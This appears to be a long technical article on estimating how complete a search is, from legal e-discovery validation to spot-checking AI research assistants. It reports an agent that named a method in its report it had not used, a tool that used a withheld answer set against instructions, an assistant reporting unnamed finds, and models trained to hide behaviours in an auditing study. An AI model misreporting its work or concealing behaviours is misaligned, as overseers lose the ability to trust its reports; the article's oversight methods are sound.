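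The plaintiffs could not have found this error from the two percentages alone. Ahmadia and colleagues report that in later litigation against Uber, the company agreed to disclose recall and prevalence, but the parties disputed whether it also had to disclose the numbers used to calculate them.

### Objections to imposed protocols

Producing parties often object to the cost of validation. At the 25 documents an hour that reviewers averaged at TREC, judging the 3,000 documents in the Broiler Chicken sample would take 120 hours. In another case, the defendants had 36 lawyers reviewing documents full time for three months, or nearly 19,000 hours, so a 120-hour test would have added less than 1% to the hours. The percentage added to the cost would be somewhat higher, since a senior lawyer has to judge the sample. But LiquiFi's first review covered only about 12,000 documents, so a sample of 3,000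 would have increased the reading by a quarter. The Broiler Chicken order allows a party to ask for smaller samples if the standard ones would be disproportionate.

Courts can also penalize excessive demands. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, an initial TAR review had a recall of 68.5%. The plaintiff insisted on 75% to 85%, and the defendant eventually reached 85%. The plaintiff then wanted a second check of another 1,850 potentially relevant documents. The court refused because he was in effect demanding 100% recall. It later ordered him to pay 80% of the TAR costs because he had pursued the review when it was already out of proportion to the case.

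Another objection, which JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* mentions, is that the rules entitle an opponent only to relevant documents, and that producing parties traditionally decide which documents are relevant. Companies may also worry that an opponent will use irrelevant documents to start other lawsuits, although a protective order can limit their use. The Broiler Chicken protocol avoids the problem by keeping the irrelevant documents private, but then the opponent can't tell whether the reviewers interpreted the request too narrowly.

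The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Uber and objected to how narrowly the company was producing documents. In July 2026, a California judge ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that it had marked irrelevant in the set used to start training its software (eDiscovery Today, *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court*, 2026). A sample of that size would very probably include at least one mistake if reviewers had wrongly rejected even 1% of the set. The judge refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%.

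Lawyers also object that disclosure would reveal their work product, meaning the notes and strategy they prepare for a case. Opponents ordinarily can't demand this material. The choice of training documents, or the instructions given to a language model, could show what a lawyer considers important. For this reason, the Broiler Chicken order requires only a general description of the training. A random sample of the results can measure recall without revealing the lawyer's instructions, so the objection is much stronger against disclosing prompts than against validation.

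### Review by language models

Two orders from the federal court in Northern California, issued a week apart in the summer of 2026, show how much the requirements for language models can vary. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn used 25 search terms to narrow the collection, then had a language-model tool called Relativity aiR make the final relevance decisions. Lawyers checked samples of its decisions. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked for the results of those checks, including elusion estimates and the error rate.

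The judge refused. LinkedIn had already described its quality checks, which satisfied the parties' existing protocol for TAR. The judge considered the request "discovery on discovery", which requires evidence of a specific deficiency. An elusion estimate is one of the main ways to find a deficiency, so without one the plaintiffs would have needed other evidence, such as a relevant document from another source that LinkedIn should have produced. The judge also allowed the search terms, noting that the plaintiffs hadn't claimed they were too narrow. The order does not bind other judges, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out.

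In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed to much fuller disclosure, and the court made their agreement an order. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the main terms. A party that uses AI for review must identify the model and version, explain how it chose the documents for the AI to review, and list the file types it left out. It must disclose every prompt and report any later change within three business days. It must also sample the documents the AI rejected, with 95% confidence and a 2-point margin of error. Elusion should not exceed 3%.

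Like any limit on elusion alone, the 3% cap does little to ensure high recall when relevant documents are rare. LiquiFi's first production would probably have passed, even though it missed 96% of the relevant documents. Only about 2.5% to 3% of LiquiFi's documents were relevant, so elusion would have been about 2.4% to 2.9%. An opponent might have had a better chance of spotting the problem from the prompts than from the elusion figure.

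Parties still argue about which measure to use. In a 2024 case against OpenAI, described by the law firm Sidley, they disagreed over whether to test recall or elusion. They also disagreed over sample size. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a 2-point margin of error, which requires about 3,400 documents under the standard formula. The defendants wanted 95% confidence with a 5-point margin, which requires 385.

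The Sedona Conference's primer covers decisions only up to 2022, so it doesn't help much with these disputes. A 2024 article in its journal, which Emory co-wrote, treats a language model as a new kind of software within two-phase TAR, where writing a prompt replaces training. As Ahmadia and colleagues explain, the article concludes that sampling can test the result in the same way. It also recommends that the person who writes the prompt not judge the test documents or know what they contain.

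Ahmadia and colleagues recommend two tests. Lawyers first refine the prompt on a small set of documents, then test it on a separate random sample of about 1,000 before running it on the whole collection. They test again at the end, because people may have changed some of the AI's decisions or added documents. A new model version or a revised prompt may require another test. Testing early can prevent an expensive mistake, but if 2% of the collection is relevant, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 relevant documents, too few to measure recall well.

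Some of their advice gives the producing party more room to defend a poor result. They suggest that, after a blind review of the sample, the reviewers see where they disagreed with the AI and reconsider those decisions. They would log every change, which matters because a reviewer who knows the AI's answer may defer to it. They also suggest that parties avoid committing to a specific recall figure in advance. This allows for unexpected difficulties but also makes it easier to lower the standard after seeing the result. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, the company that makes the tool LinkedIn used.

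### What an opponent adds

In a lawsuit, the searcher's opponent benefits from finding what the search missed, and may know things that the searcher doesn't. Toku, for example, knew of a hiring questionnaire with "Prompt" in its title, so in its second search LiquiFi looked for files with that word in their names and for phrases from the known questionnaires. In the Uber case, the FTC complained in March 2026 that the company had produced only 72 documents (Atkins, 2026, *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight*). The judge ordered Uber to produce more. By early July it had handed over about 18,000 documents from employees' files, and said that this production was only a quarter complete.

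Courts can also penalize a bad search. A lawyer who certifies a discovery response without a reasonable inquiry risks sanctions under Rule 26(g). In *Youngevity v. Smith* (2017), the plaintiffs handed over 4.2 million pages that matched search terms without checking whether they were relevant, and mistakenly left out another 700,000 documents. The court told them either to review the documents properly or to pay for the defendants to sort them with TAR. It also made them pay the defendants' costs of bringing the dispute to court.

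A private user of an AI research assistant normally has neither of these protections. No opposing party looks for missing documents, and the assistant faces no penalty for reporting an incomplete search as finished. The user may also want to believe the report because accepting it saves work. No judge will order a sample of the null set, so it will be sampled only if the user arranges it.

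## Checking a search when the collection cannot be listed

Users often can't sample the null set, because random sampling requires a list of the documents that the search left out, and nobody has such a list for the open web or the whole scientific literature. An overseer can still compare the search with documents already known to be relevant, a second search, documents that narrowly failed to match the query, or the combined results of many searches. None of these checks gives an unbiased estimate of recall. Their errors usually make a search look more complete than it is, so they are better at exposing a poor search than at confirming a good one.

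### Known items

In a known-item check, the overseer collects some relevant documents without using the search, then counts how many of them the search found. Suppose a specialist lists 30 papers on a drug's side effects without seeing the search results, and the search found 27. Estimated recall is 90%, with an exact 95% interval from 73% to 98%.

That interval is calculated as if the 30 papers were a random sample of the relevant literature. But a specialist is more likely to name well-known papers, which are also easier to find, so true recall may be lower.

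*A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends collecting the known papers before designing the search. They should come from varied sources, such as earlier reviews and experts' own collections, and preferably not from the databases that the search will use. Researchers haven't settled how many papers are enough, and published sets have ranged from 15 to 1,347. Few reviewers report such a check. Lagisz and colleagues found it reported in one of 100 systematic reviews from 2022 and one of 100 Cochrane protocols.

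When Lagisz and colleagues test a query in one database, they drop any known papers that the database doesn't contain. This tests the query's wording fairly, but an overseer judging the whole search should keep those papers in the count. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* examined 302 citations from published reviews. Searching two large medical databases, MEDLINE and Embase, and checking reference lists could have found 280 of them, or 93%. Of the 22 missing citations, 12 were abstracts that neither database indexed. Dropping those 12 from the count would raise the figure to 97%, even though the search would have found no more citations.

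An easy check is to compare a search's results with other people's reference lists. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey paper, covers 79 of the relevant papers cited by the two most similar surveys, a recall of 95% with an interval from 88% to 98%. The paper presents this figure as recall relative to those two lists, not to all relevant work. The check can't detect a line of research that all three surveys missed.

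In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested AI searches against 102 known articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. OpenAI's two tools did best, with 42 of the articles for Codex and 40 for ChatGPT Deep Research. Google's Gemini Deep Research found 16. Anthropic's Claude found 15 when it ran in Claude Code but only 7 through its web interface. Together, the five tools found 57 different articles.

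The missed articles also suggested that the tools had trouble accessing the text of some articles. The tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. In the journal *Weather*, they found 2 of the 11 articles from before 2005, whose text is available online only as scanned images. The researchers then ran two of the tools again after logging in to a university library. Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

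The test also had two problems that an overseer should expect. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. The second problem is that a list of known items is useless as a test if the assistant can find the list. The researchers had to discard the results of another tool, NotebookLM, because it had used the published dataset of the 102 articles despite an instruction not to.

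### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture estimates the number of relevant documents from the overlap between two searches. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), the simple version goes back to a study of migrating fish in 1896 and a count of waterfowl in 1930. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch.

Suppose search A finds 60 relevant papers, search B finds 50, and 40 papers appear in both lists. A therefore found 40 of B's 50 papers, or 80%. If A was just as likely to find the papers that B missed, A's recall is about 80% and the total number of relevant papers is about 60/0.8, or 75.

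The Chapman estimate is a version that works better for small numbers. With n1 and n2 papers found by the two searches and m found by both, it is

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (61 × 51)/41 − 1 = 74.9.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, also give a formula for its variance:

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)) = 8.8.

The standard error is the square root of 8.8, or about 3, so the 95% interval for the total runs from about 69 to 81. The two searches together found 70 different papers, so the lower end should be 70. A's recall is then between 74% and 86%.

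This interval covers only chance variation. It assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that A is equally likely to find a relevant paper whether or not B found it. Suppose both searches used an index that lacks another 50 relevant papers. The true total would be 125 and A's recall would be 48%, but the counts would still be 60, 50 and 40, so the formula would still give 80%.

Searches can also be dependent when the index is complete, because some papers are easier to find than others. Say there are 100 relevant papers, and each search finds 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 50 papers, and on average they share 41. The Chapman estimate is then 61 relevant papers, which implies that each search has a recall of 82% when its true recall is 50%. In two searches of the same literature, some papers are usually hard for both searches to find, so the method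 tends to overestimate recall.

The estimated total can also be too high. For example, if one searcher covers journals and another covers conference papers, they will share few finds. Irrelevant papers and unrecognized duplicates in the lists also raise the estimate, so someone needs to remove them before calculating it.

One conclusion doesn't depend on independence. A found 60 of the 70 papers now known, so its recall can't be above 86%.

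### Capture-recapture in systematic reviews

Spoor and colleagues searched for randomized trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*, once through MEDLINE and once by reading the journal page by page. The reader overlooked some trials, and the MEDLINE search missed others because they were badly indexed. Because the two searches missed trials for different reasons, it was more plausible than usual that their misses were independent. Spoor and colleagues estimated that only two trials were missing from both searches.

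Three later studies compared searches of several medical databases: *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* (Kastner, Straus and colleagues, 2009), *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* (Stelfox, Foster and colleagues, 2013), and *Capture-mark-recapture as a tool for estimating the number of articles available* (Lane, Dykeman and colleagues, 2013). With more than two databases, researchers fit a statistical model to the pattern of overlaps instead of using the Chapman formula.

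| Study and articles counted | Found | Estimated total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues, diabetes trials in one journal | 158 | 160 (158 to 164) |
| Kastner and colleagues, osteoporosis, after full-text screening | 42 | 49 |
| Stelfox and colleagues, trauma care, two databases | 174 | 186 (180 to 194) |
| Stelfox and colleagues, trauma care, three databases | 186 | 236 (211 to 284) |
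| Lane and colleagues, hospital rounds, articles in the final review | 38 | 48 (39 to 131) |

The trauma results show how misleading the interval can be. After two databases, the reviewers appeared to have 94% of the articles. The third database added 12, which brought the count to 186, the total the method had predicted. But the new estimate of the total was 236, well above the top of the earlier interval. If it is right, the first two databases had supplied only 74% of the articles.

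The interval from Lane and colleagues is so wide that the final review could have included anywhere from 29% to 97% of the relevant articles. The estimate also depends on the choice of model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two reviews that Rücker and colleagues analyzed with both a hand-picked model and one that software selected. The estimated number of missing articles was 82 or 127 for one review, and 140 or 188 for the other. Nobody knows the true totals, so we can't tell from these studies which model was more accurate.

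### Two runs of one AI model

Two lists made by running an AI research assistant twice are easy to get but not independent. Both runs use the same model, and usually the same search tools, so they can miss the same documents. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training AI research agents, sent identical queries to a search engine a short time apart and found that, on average, about 7.7 of the top ten results were the same.

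Two runs of a search sometimes return the same papers. The Chapman estimate of the total then equals the length of the list, so recall appears to be 100% however many papers are missing. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated search on Reddit, repeating a query about the larger communities returned exactly the same sources 41.8% of the time.

Other runs hardly overlap. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's system the same cybersecurity question ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 web addresses, and a typical pair of reports shared only one or two. With one shared address, the Chapman estimate would be about 3,200 sources, and with two it would be about 2,100. Neither figure means much, because the reports weren't trying to list every relevant source, and different addresses can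 lead to the same material. The runs also may not be independent despite the low overlap, since they could all be drawing on the same part of the web. But if a user had asked for every relevant source, so little overlap would be a clear sign that a single run was incomplete.

The Spanish plume test allows a rough check of the Chapman estimate against a known total. Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, both running GPT-5.6 Sol. Since all five tools together found only 57, these two lists must have shared at least 25. The Chapman estimate is therefore at most 67, although there were at least 102 articles to find. That estimate would put Codex's recall at 63% or more, when it was really 41%.

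A model from another company may help, but it could face the same paywalls or use the same search engine. A better check pairs searches that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as an AI search and a search by a specialist who follows references from paper to paper. In the study of diagnostic test reviews, searches of the two databases missed 46 citations, 24 of which were in the reference lists of other included papers.

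An overseer should also recalculate any total an assistant offers. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which tests AI agents on research tasks, describes an agent instructed to use capture-recapture to estimate how many unique, high-value documents several sources held. The agent named the method in its report but had scaled up from a small sample instead, and its estimate was far from the true value. Anyone who has n1, n2 and m can repeat the Chapman calculation in a minute.

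### Searching just outside the query

The STAIRS researchers looked for missed documents among those that almost matched a query. In Blair's method for doing this, each new query excludes documents that contain one of the original search terms but still requires all the others.

In this invented example, a search for statin AND "kidney injury" AND elderly found 40 relevant papers. The overseer runs three new queries, has someone check a random sample of 60 papers from each for relevance, and uses the samples to estimate how many relevant papers each query returned.

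| New query | Papers | Relevant in sample of 60 | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| statin AND "kidney injury" NOT elderly | 600 | 3 | 30 |
| statin AND elderly NOT "kidney injury" | 900 | 2 | 30 |
| "kidney injury" AND elderly NOT statin | 1,200 | 1 | 20 |

The missed papers might contain "over 75", "renal failure" or "atorvastatin" instead of the expected words. If the search found 40 relevant papers and missed an estimated 80, its estimated recall is 40/120, or 33%. As in STAIRS, this is an upper bound, apart from sampling error.

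Reversing a term with NOT, rather than dropping it, keeps the new results from overlapping with one another or with the original ones, so nobody judges a paper twice. The overseer can also reverse two or more terms. A query with n terms has 2ⁿ − 2 variations with some but not all terms reversed, which is 6 for three terms and 14 for four. Blair suggested reporting how many terms the evaluator had reversed, so that readers could compare recall figures based on similar effort.

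No variation finds a paper that contains none of the original terms, such as a report of dialysis in an 82-year-old taking Lipitor. Adding synonyms to each term before reversing it helps find more papers, but only through words that someone thought of. Blair reported that most of the missed documents in the STAIRS study were in these neighboring sets, although the researchers had looked mainly there.

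The method requires a database that supports the operators AND and NOT and lists every match. It doesn't suit a web search engine that shows only its top results, since the overseer can't draw a random sample from the rest.

### Pooling many searches

TREC has long built test collections by pooling, which means combining the results of many systems, having people judge them, and treating everything outside the pool as irrelevant. As in Tenopir's test of *Harvard Business Review* articles, this makes recall look too high if all the searches missed some of the same relevant documents. If the 57 articles that the five AI tools found had been the only known ones about the Spanish plume, Codex, which found 42 of them, would have seemed to have a recall of 74%.

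In *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, Oard, Hedin and colleagues tested the assumption that documents outside the pool are not relevant. Ten teams searched 6.9 million tobacco-industry documents in 64 runs, each returning up to 100,000 results per topic. The pools also included results from some standard keyword queries and held between about 620,000 and 1.6 million documents. The organizers then had reviewers judge a random sample of documents that no search had returned. Across 25 topics, the reviewers marked 8 of 889 as relevant, or about 1%.

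Even a rate of 0.9% would matter, because 5 to 6 million documents lay outside each pool. At that rate, about 50,000 of them would be relevant, nearly as many as the average of 59,000 estimated inside the pools for the same topics. Measured recall would then be almost twice the true figure.

The 1% could also consist entirely of documents that reviewers wrongly marked as relevant. The organizers reread the one document that a reviewer had marked "highly relevant" and didn't think it was relevant. They had concluded the same about all three such documents the year before. They excluded a 26th topic because reviewers had marked 11 of its 33 random documents as relevant, and none of those the organizers reread seemed relevant. The test therefore can't distinguish a nearly complete pool from one that missed almost half of the relevant documents.

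Other evidence also suggested that the pools were incomplete. In a typical run, more than 10% of the lowest-ranked quarter of the results that teams could submit were still relevant, so deeper searches would probably have found more relevant documents. For seven topics that TREC used in both 2007 and 2008, the average estimated number of relevant documents rose from about 13,700 to 36,200. The 2008 pools went four times as deep, but changes in the teams or reviewers, or sampling error, could also explain the increase.

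A pool of AI results alone may be particularly narrow. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions, some by people and some by language models, on records that a search had already found. Of 316 records confirmed as eligible, seven appeared in only one set, and all seven were in sets made by people. Researchers had confirmed eligibility only for records that at least one of four original workflows had let through, so they couldn't count eligible records that all four had missed.

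## Planning a spot-check of an AI research assistant

If an AI research assistant has searched a fixed collection, such as a company's e-mails, an overseer can check the result as follows:

1. Write down what the search must find and what a miss would cost.
2. Choose the recall threshold and the sample sizes before seeing any results.
3. Have the system log what it searched, what it opened and what its tools cut off.
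4. Draw random samples using a list of the collection that the assistant did not make.
5. Have someone judge the samples blind.
6. Calculate recall with its interval, and apply the threshold.
7. Read the missed documents before ordering more searching.

### The request and the threshold

Suppose a manufacturer has 20,000 e-mails about one of its pumps and wants every e-mail that reports a leak. The written request should settle borderline cases, such as whether a forwarded complaint counts. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a written validation plan, which can be one page in a simple case. The plan should specify who will judge the samples and what result would require more work.

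The recall threshold depends on how serious a miss would be. If the manufacturer wants to know which part leaks most often, 75% recall may be enough, provided the misses don't mostly concern one part. If a single e-mail about an injured customer would force the manufacturer to stop selling the pump, it also needs a separate search for that kind of e-mail.

### What the system should log

An assistant's final report is a poor record of its search. *MiroEval* (2026), a test of AI research agents, found that their reports routinely contained claims that did not come from the documented search steps. The agents may have invented these claims, reached them through reasoning they didn't write down, or found them in steps the software didn't log.

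*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes software that keeps a fuller log, which includes the complete text sent to the model before each response, every tool the agent used and every change to its files. The agent has no access to this software. A researcher can read the log to see what the model received instead of inferring it from the answer.

*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that also keeps the log outside the agent's control. Each action adds a line to a text file, and the software never changes earlier lines. When the agent runs a program of its own, the log can't show what happened inside the program, and the software can only compare the project folder before and after. The Codex assistants in the MExAS tests searched mainly with such programs, so an overseer should also require them to save a list of the documents that each filter rule matched.

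For a search, these entries are the most useful:

| Log entry | What the overseer can learn |
|---|---|
| Each query or filter rule, with its number of matches | Which wording the search depended on |
| Each document opened, and how much of its text reached a model | Which documents no model read |
| Each tool's limit on results, with the total available | Where the tools cut off results |
| Files that failed to open | Which documents the assistant could not search |
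| The model and version, including any sub-agents | Whether earlier test results still apply |

An overseer can start with a quick check, comparing how much text the assistant processed with how much the collection contains. Zhang and colleagues did this by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The Codex assistants processed only 6% to 8% as many tokens as the collections contained, so they can't have read most of the text. Claude Opus 5.5 and its sub-agents processed 2.56 times as many tokens as the collections contained, but a high figure doesn't prove that an assistant read everything, since it may have read some documents repeatedly.

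An AI research assistant can find a relevant document without reading it. Of the 2,057 contradicted statements that GPT-6.1-Sol found, 1,523 had never appeared in its tools' output. An overseer can use the log to decide where to look for misses, but needs to check a sample to estimate how many there are.

### Drawing the samples and calculating recall

The assistant returns 900 of the 20,000 e-mails. The overseer gets a full list from the mail server, because the assistant's own index might leave out files it couldn't open. The overseer then removes the 900 from the full list, leaving a null set of 19,100.

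The overseer draws 200 e-mails at random from the 900 and 1,000 from the null set, shuffles them together and removes anything that reveals which set each came from. Someone who knows the subject and took no part in the search then judges all 1,200. At 25 documents an hour, this takes 48 hours, though short e-mails should go faster.

The judge marks 170 of the 200 returned e-mails as relevant, and 9 of the 1,000 from the null set.

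- Found: 900 × 170/200 = 765
- Missed: 19,100 × 9/1,000 = about 172
- Recall: 765 / (765 + 172) = about 82%

The exact 95% interval for 9 in 1,000 is 0.41% to 1.70%, so the search missed between about 79 and 325 relevant e-mails. If we treat the 765 as exact, recall is between 70% and 91%. The 765 is also an estimate, but allowing for that would widen the recall range by less than a percentage point at each end.

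Checking only the sources an assistant cites, here the 200 returned e-mails, would measure precision (85%) but not recall. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, explains that an omission leaves nothing in the output to check, so the only way to find it is to redo the work. Sampling the null set redoes about 5% of that work.

Asking a second model whether anything is missing takes less effort but is unreliable. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this with notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then had models judge each note against the consultation's transcript. Eight versions of the judge scored 79% to 94% at telling a flawed note from the intact version when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one was missing. Guessing would score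 50%.

The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. These models could build their list from the full transcript. A model that reads only a search report has no such source, but an overseer can supply a list of documents already known to be relevant.

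### If the threshold was 75%

The overseer has to state in the plan whether 75% applies to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval, because the two rules lead to different results here.

The search passes under a rule that requires an estimated recall of at least 75%. This rule is lenient, because a search with a true recall of 70% would pass about one time in five with a null-set sample of this size.

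If the overseer has to be 95% confident that recall is at least 75%, the search fails, because the one-sided lower limit is 72%. The search would have passed only if the null-set sample had contained at most seven relevant e-mails. Recall may still be 75% or higher, but the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out a lower figure.

A sample of 2,000 with 18 relevant e-mails, the same 0.9%, would just have passed. But the overseer can't read another 1,000 now and treat the total as one planned sample, because extra chances to pass make a lucky result more likely. The larger sample had to be chosen before the search. If a search missed 172 e-mails, the null-set sample would need to contain between 3,000 and 4,000 e-mails for the search to pass the strict test four times in five.

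### Reading the misses

An overseer can use the nine missed e-mails to decide what to do next. Suppose six of them contain nothing but an attached scanned letter, and the log shows that the assistant's tools couldn't read scans. Those six represent about 115 of the estimated 172 misses. The assistant would not find them by searching again with more synonyms.

Ahmadia and colleagues suggest reviewing the categories where errors cluster and then repeating the validation. If the mail server lists 400 unread e-mails with scanned attachments, a person can read them all in about two days. Suppose 110 of them are relevant, bringing the total found to about 875. The other three misses in the sample suggest about 57 remain, which would put recall at 94%.

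That figure is probably too high. The overseer chose this category because the sample happened to contain many misses there, so the same sample is likely to understate the misses elsewhere. A fresh random sample from the remaining e-mails avoids this problem.

The misses may also show that more searching isn't worthwhile, for instance if all nine are copies of complaints the assistant had already returned.

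### Looking for one decisive document

A random sample of 1,000 of the 19,100 e-mails in the null set has about a 5% chance of containing any particular e-mail. To have a 95% chance of seeing the one report of an injured customer, the overseer would have to read 95% of the null set. Random sampling can estimate how common misses are, but it is a poor way to find a rare, serious one.

Finding an injury report takes a directed search. The overseer could read the mailboxes of the people most likely to receive one, check the days after known accidents, and search for words such as "hospital", "burn" and "lawyer". The overseer should leave documents found this way out of the recall calculation, because they are not a random sample. If nothing turns up, the overseer should report which mailboxes, dates and words the search covered, since a recall of 82% doesn't rule out an injury report.

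### Human checkers and rare targets

Fewer than 1% of the e-mails in the null set are relevant, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated this in visual search. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

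Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings also differed in other ways. For example, the radiologists knew the later session was a study.

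*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people are much more willing to answer "absent" when targets are rare. Rarity doesn't consistently reduce their ability to tell targets from other items. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The effect was weaker when people weren't told after each answer whether they were right, and document checkers usually aren't told.

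Some of the misses happen because people answer too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that letting them correct their answers readily reduces misses. These experiments used images, so the size of the effect when people read e-mails is unknown.

Adding checkers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed slightly more. Voting didn't help because students were more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to recognize it. If each person has a 49% chance of recognizing a cancerous cell, and their errors are independent, a majority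 of three will recognize it with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51, or 48.5%.

Shuffling the two samples together raises the proportion of relevant e-mails in what the judge reads from 0.9% to about 15%, and makes the judge more likely to apply the same standard to both samples. If the judge overlooks the same share of relevant e-mails in each, the errors cancel in the recall calculation. Suppose instead that the judge read the samples separately and missed 12% of the relevant e-mails in the first and 30% in the second, as in the mammography study. The same counts of 170 and 9 would then mean a true recall of 78% instead of 82%.

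The overseer can also plant e-mails already known to be relevant, count how many the judge recognizes, and remove them before calculating recall. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets can also reduce misses. Students looking for a rare letter T found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with a known T and told them the answer afterward. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted and real targets were of the same kind. Planted e-mails should therefore include both obvious cases and hard ones, such as a leak described as "some dampness".

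Planting known cases is a more dependable way to measure misses than to prevent them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting them was no better at reducing missed targets than having two people check each image.

### Pooling many small searches

A small search may not justify reading 1,000 documents. Suppose an assistant runs 40 similar searches in a month. Each finds 50 documents that people have confirmed as relevant and leaves out 2,000 others. If an overseer reads a sample of 50 documents that one search left out and finds none relevant, the overseer can conclude only that that search's recall is at least 30%.

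Across all 40 searches, samples of this size add up to 2,000 documents. If 10 of them are relevant, the searches missed about 400 relevant documents, compared with the 2,000 they found. Their combined recall is 83%, with an interval of 73% to 91%.

The overseer can add the raw counts here because they sampled the same share of every null set. If the shares differed, the overseer should estimate the misses in each search separately and add the estimates, as with a stratified sample.

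The 83% is for all of the month's searches combined. It would be the same if 36 searches had missed nothing and the other four had each missed 100 documents, which would give those four a recall of 33%. Zhang writes more generally that a statistical guarantee covers a population of requests, not a particular answer, and calls confusing the two "a common source of overclaiming".

Pooled results are a poor guide to a search unlike those in the pool. Recall in MExAS depended heavily on the task and the size of the collection, so an overseer can learn little about a search of 300,000 medical papers from a month of small contract searches. The overseer should start a new pool when the model version or search tool changes. The pool should also include every search or a random selection of them, since users may check mainly the ones they already doubt.

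Pooling is safer when the question is about the combined result. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend drawing a single random sample from the whole collection when different methods have reviewed different parts of it. In their example, people, machine-learning software and a language model each review part of a million documents. A sample of 1,600 contains 400 relevant documents, of which the review found 350, so overall recall is 87.5%. That figure could still hide a weak method. If people had reviewed 80 of the 400 relevant documents and missed 40, recall would be 50% for their part and 97% for the rest.

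### Audits that look for faults in AI systems

An audit of an AI system looks for faults, such as a hidden tendency to flatter users. A short list of findings could mean that the system has few faults or that the audit missed most of them. If a system has four faults and an audit has an independent 60% chance of detecting each one, it would miss all four only 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the time, so an audit that finds nothing is good evidence that there are fewer than four. If the chance of detecting each fault is only 20%, the audit would find nothing 5.5% of the time even in a system with 13 faults.

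Researchers can measure an audit's recall, the share of faults it finds, by planting the faults themselves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to have one hidden behavior each, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about the behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

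Success rates varied widely around these averages. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples. Results also varied by fault. When the agent could only chat with the model, it found a behavior related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries from another auditing program, it found the animal welfare behavior in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor therefore needs to plant several kinds of fault and record the results for each kind separately.

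The agent also knew that every model had something to find. A real auditor doesn't have that assurance, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that a human auditor would miss more faults without it.

Recall also depends on how much the auditor examines. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked short financial briefs that contained planted errors. It caught none when it could not look anything up in the companies' accounts, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all with nine. An auditor's recall may therefore be much higher in a thorough test than in a quick check.

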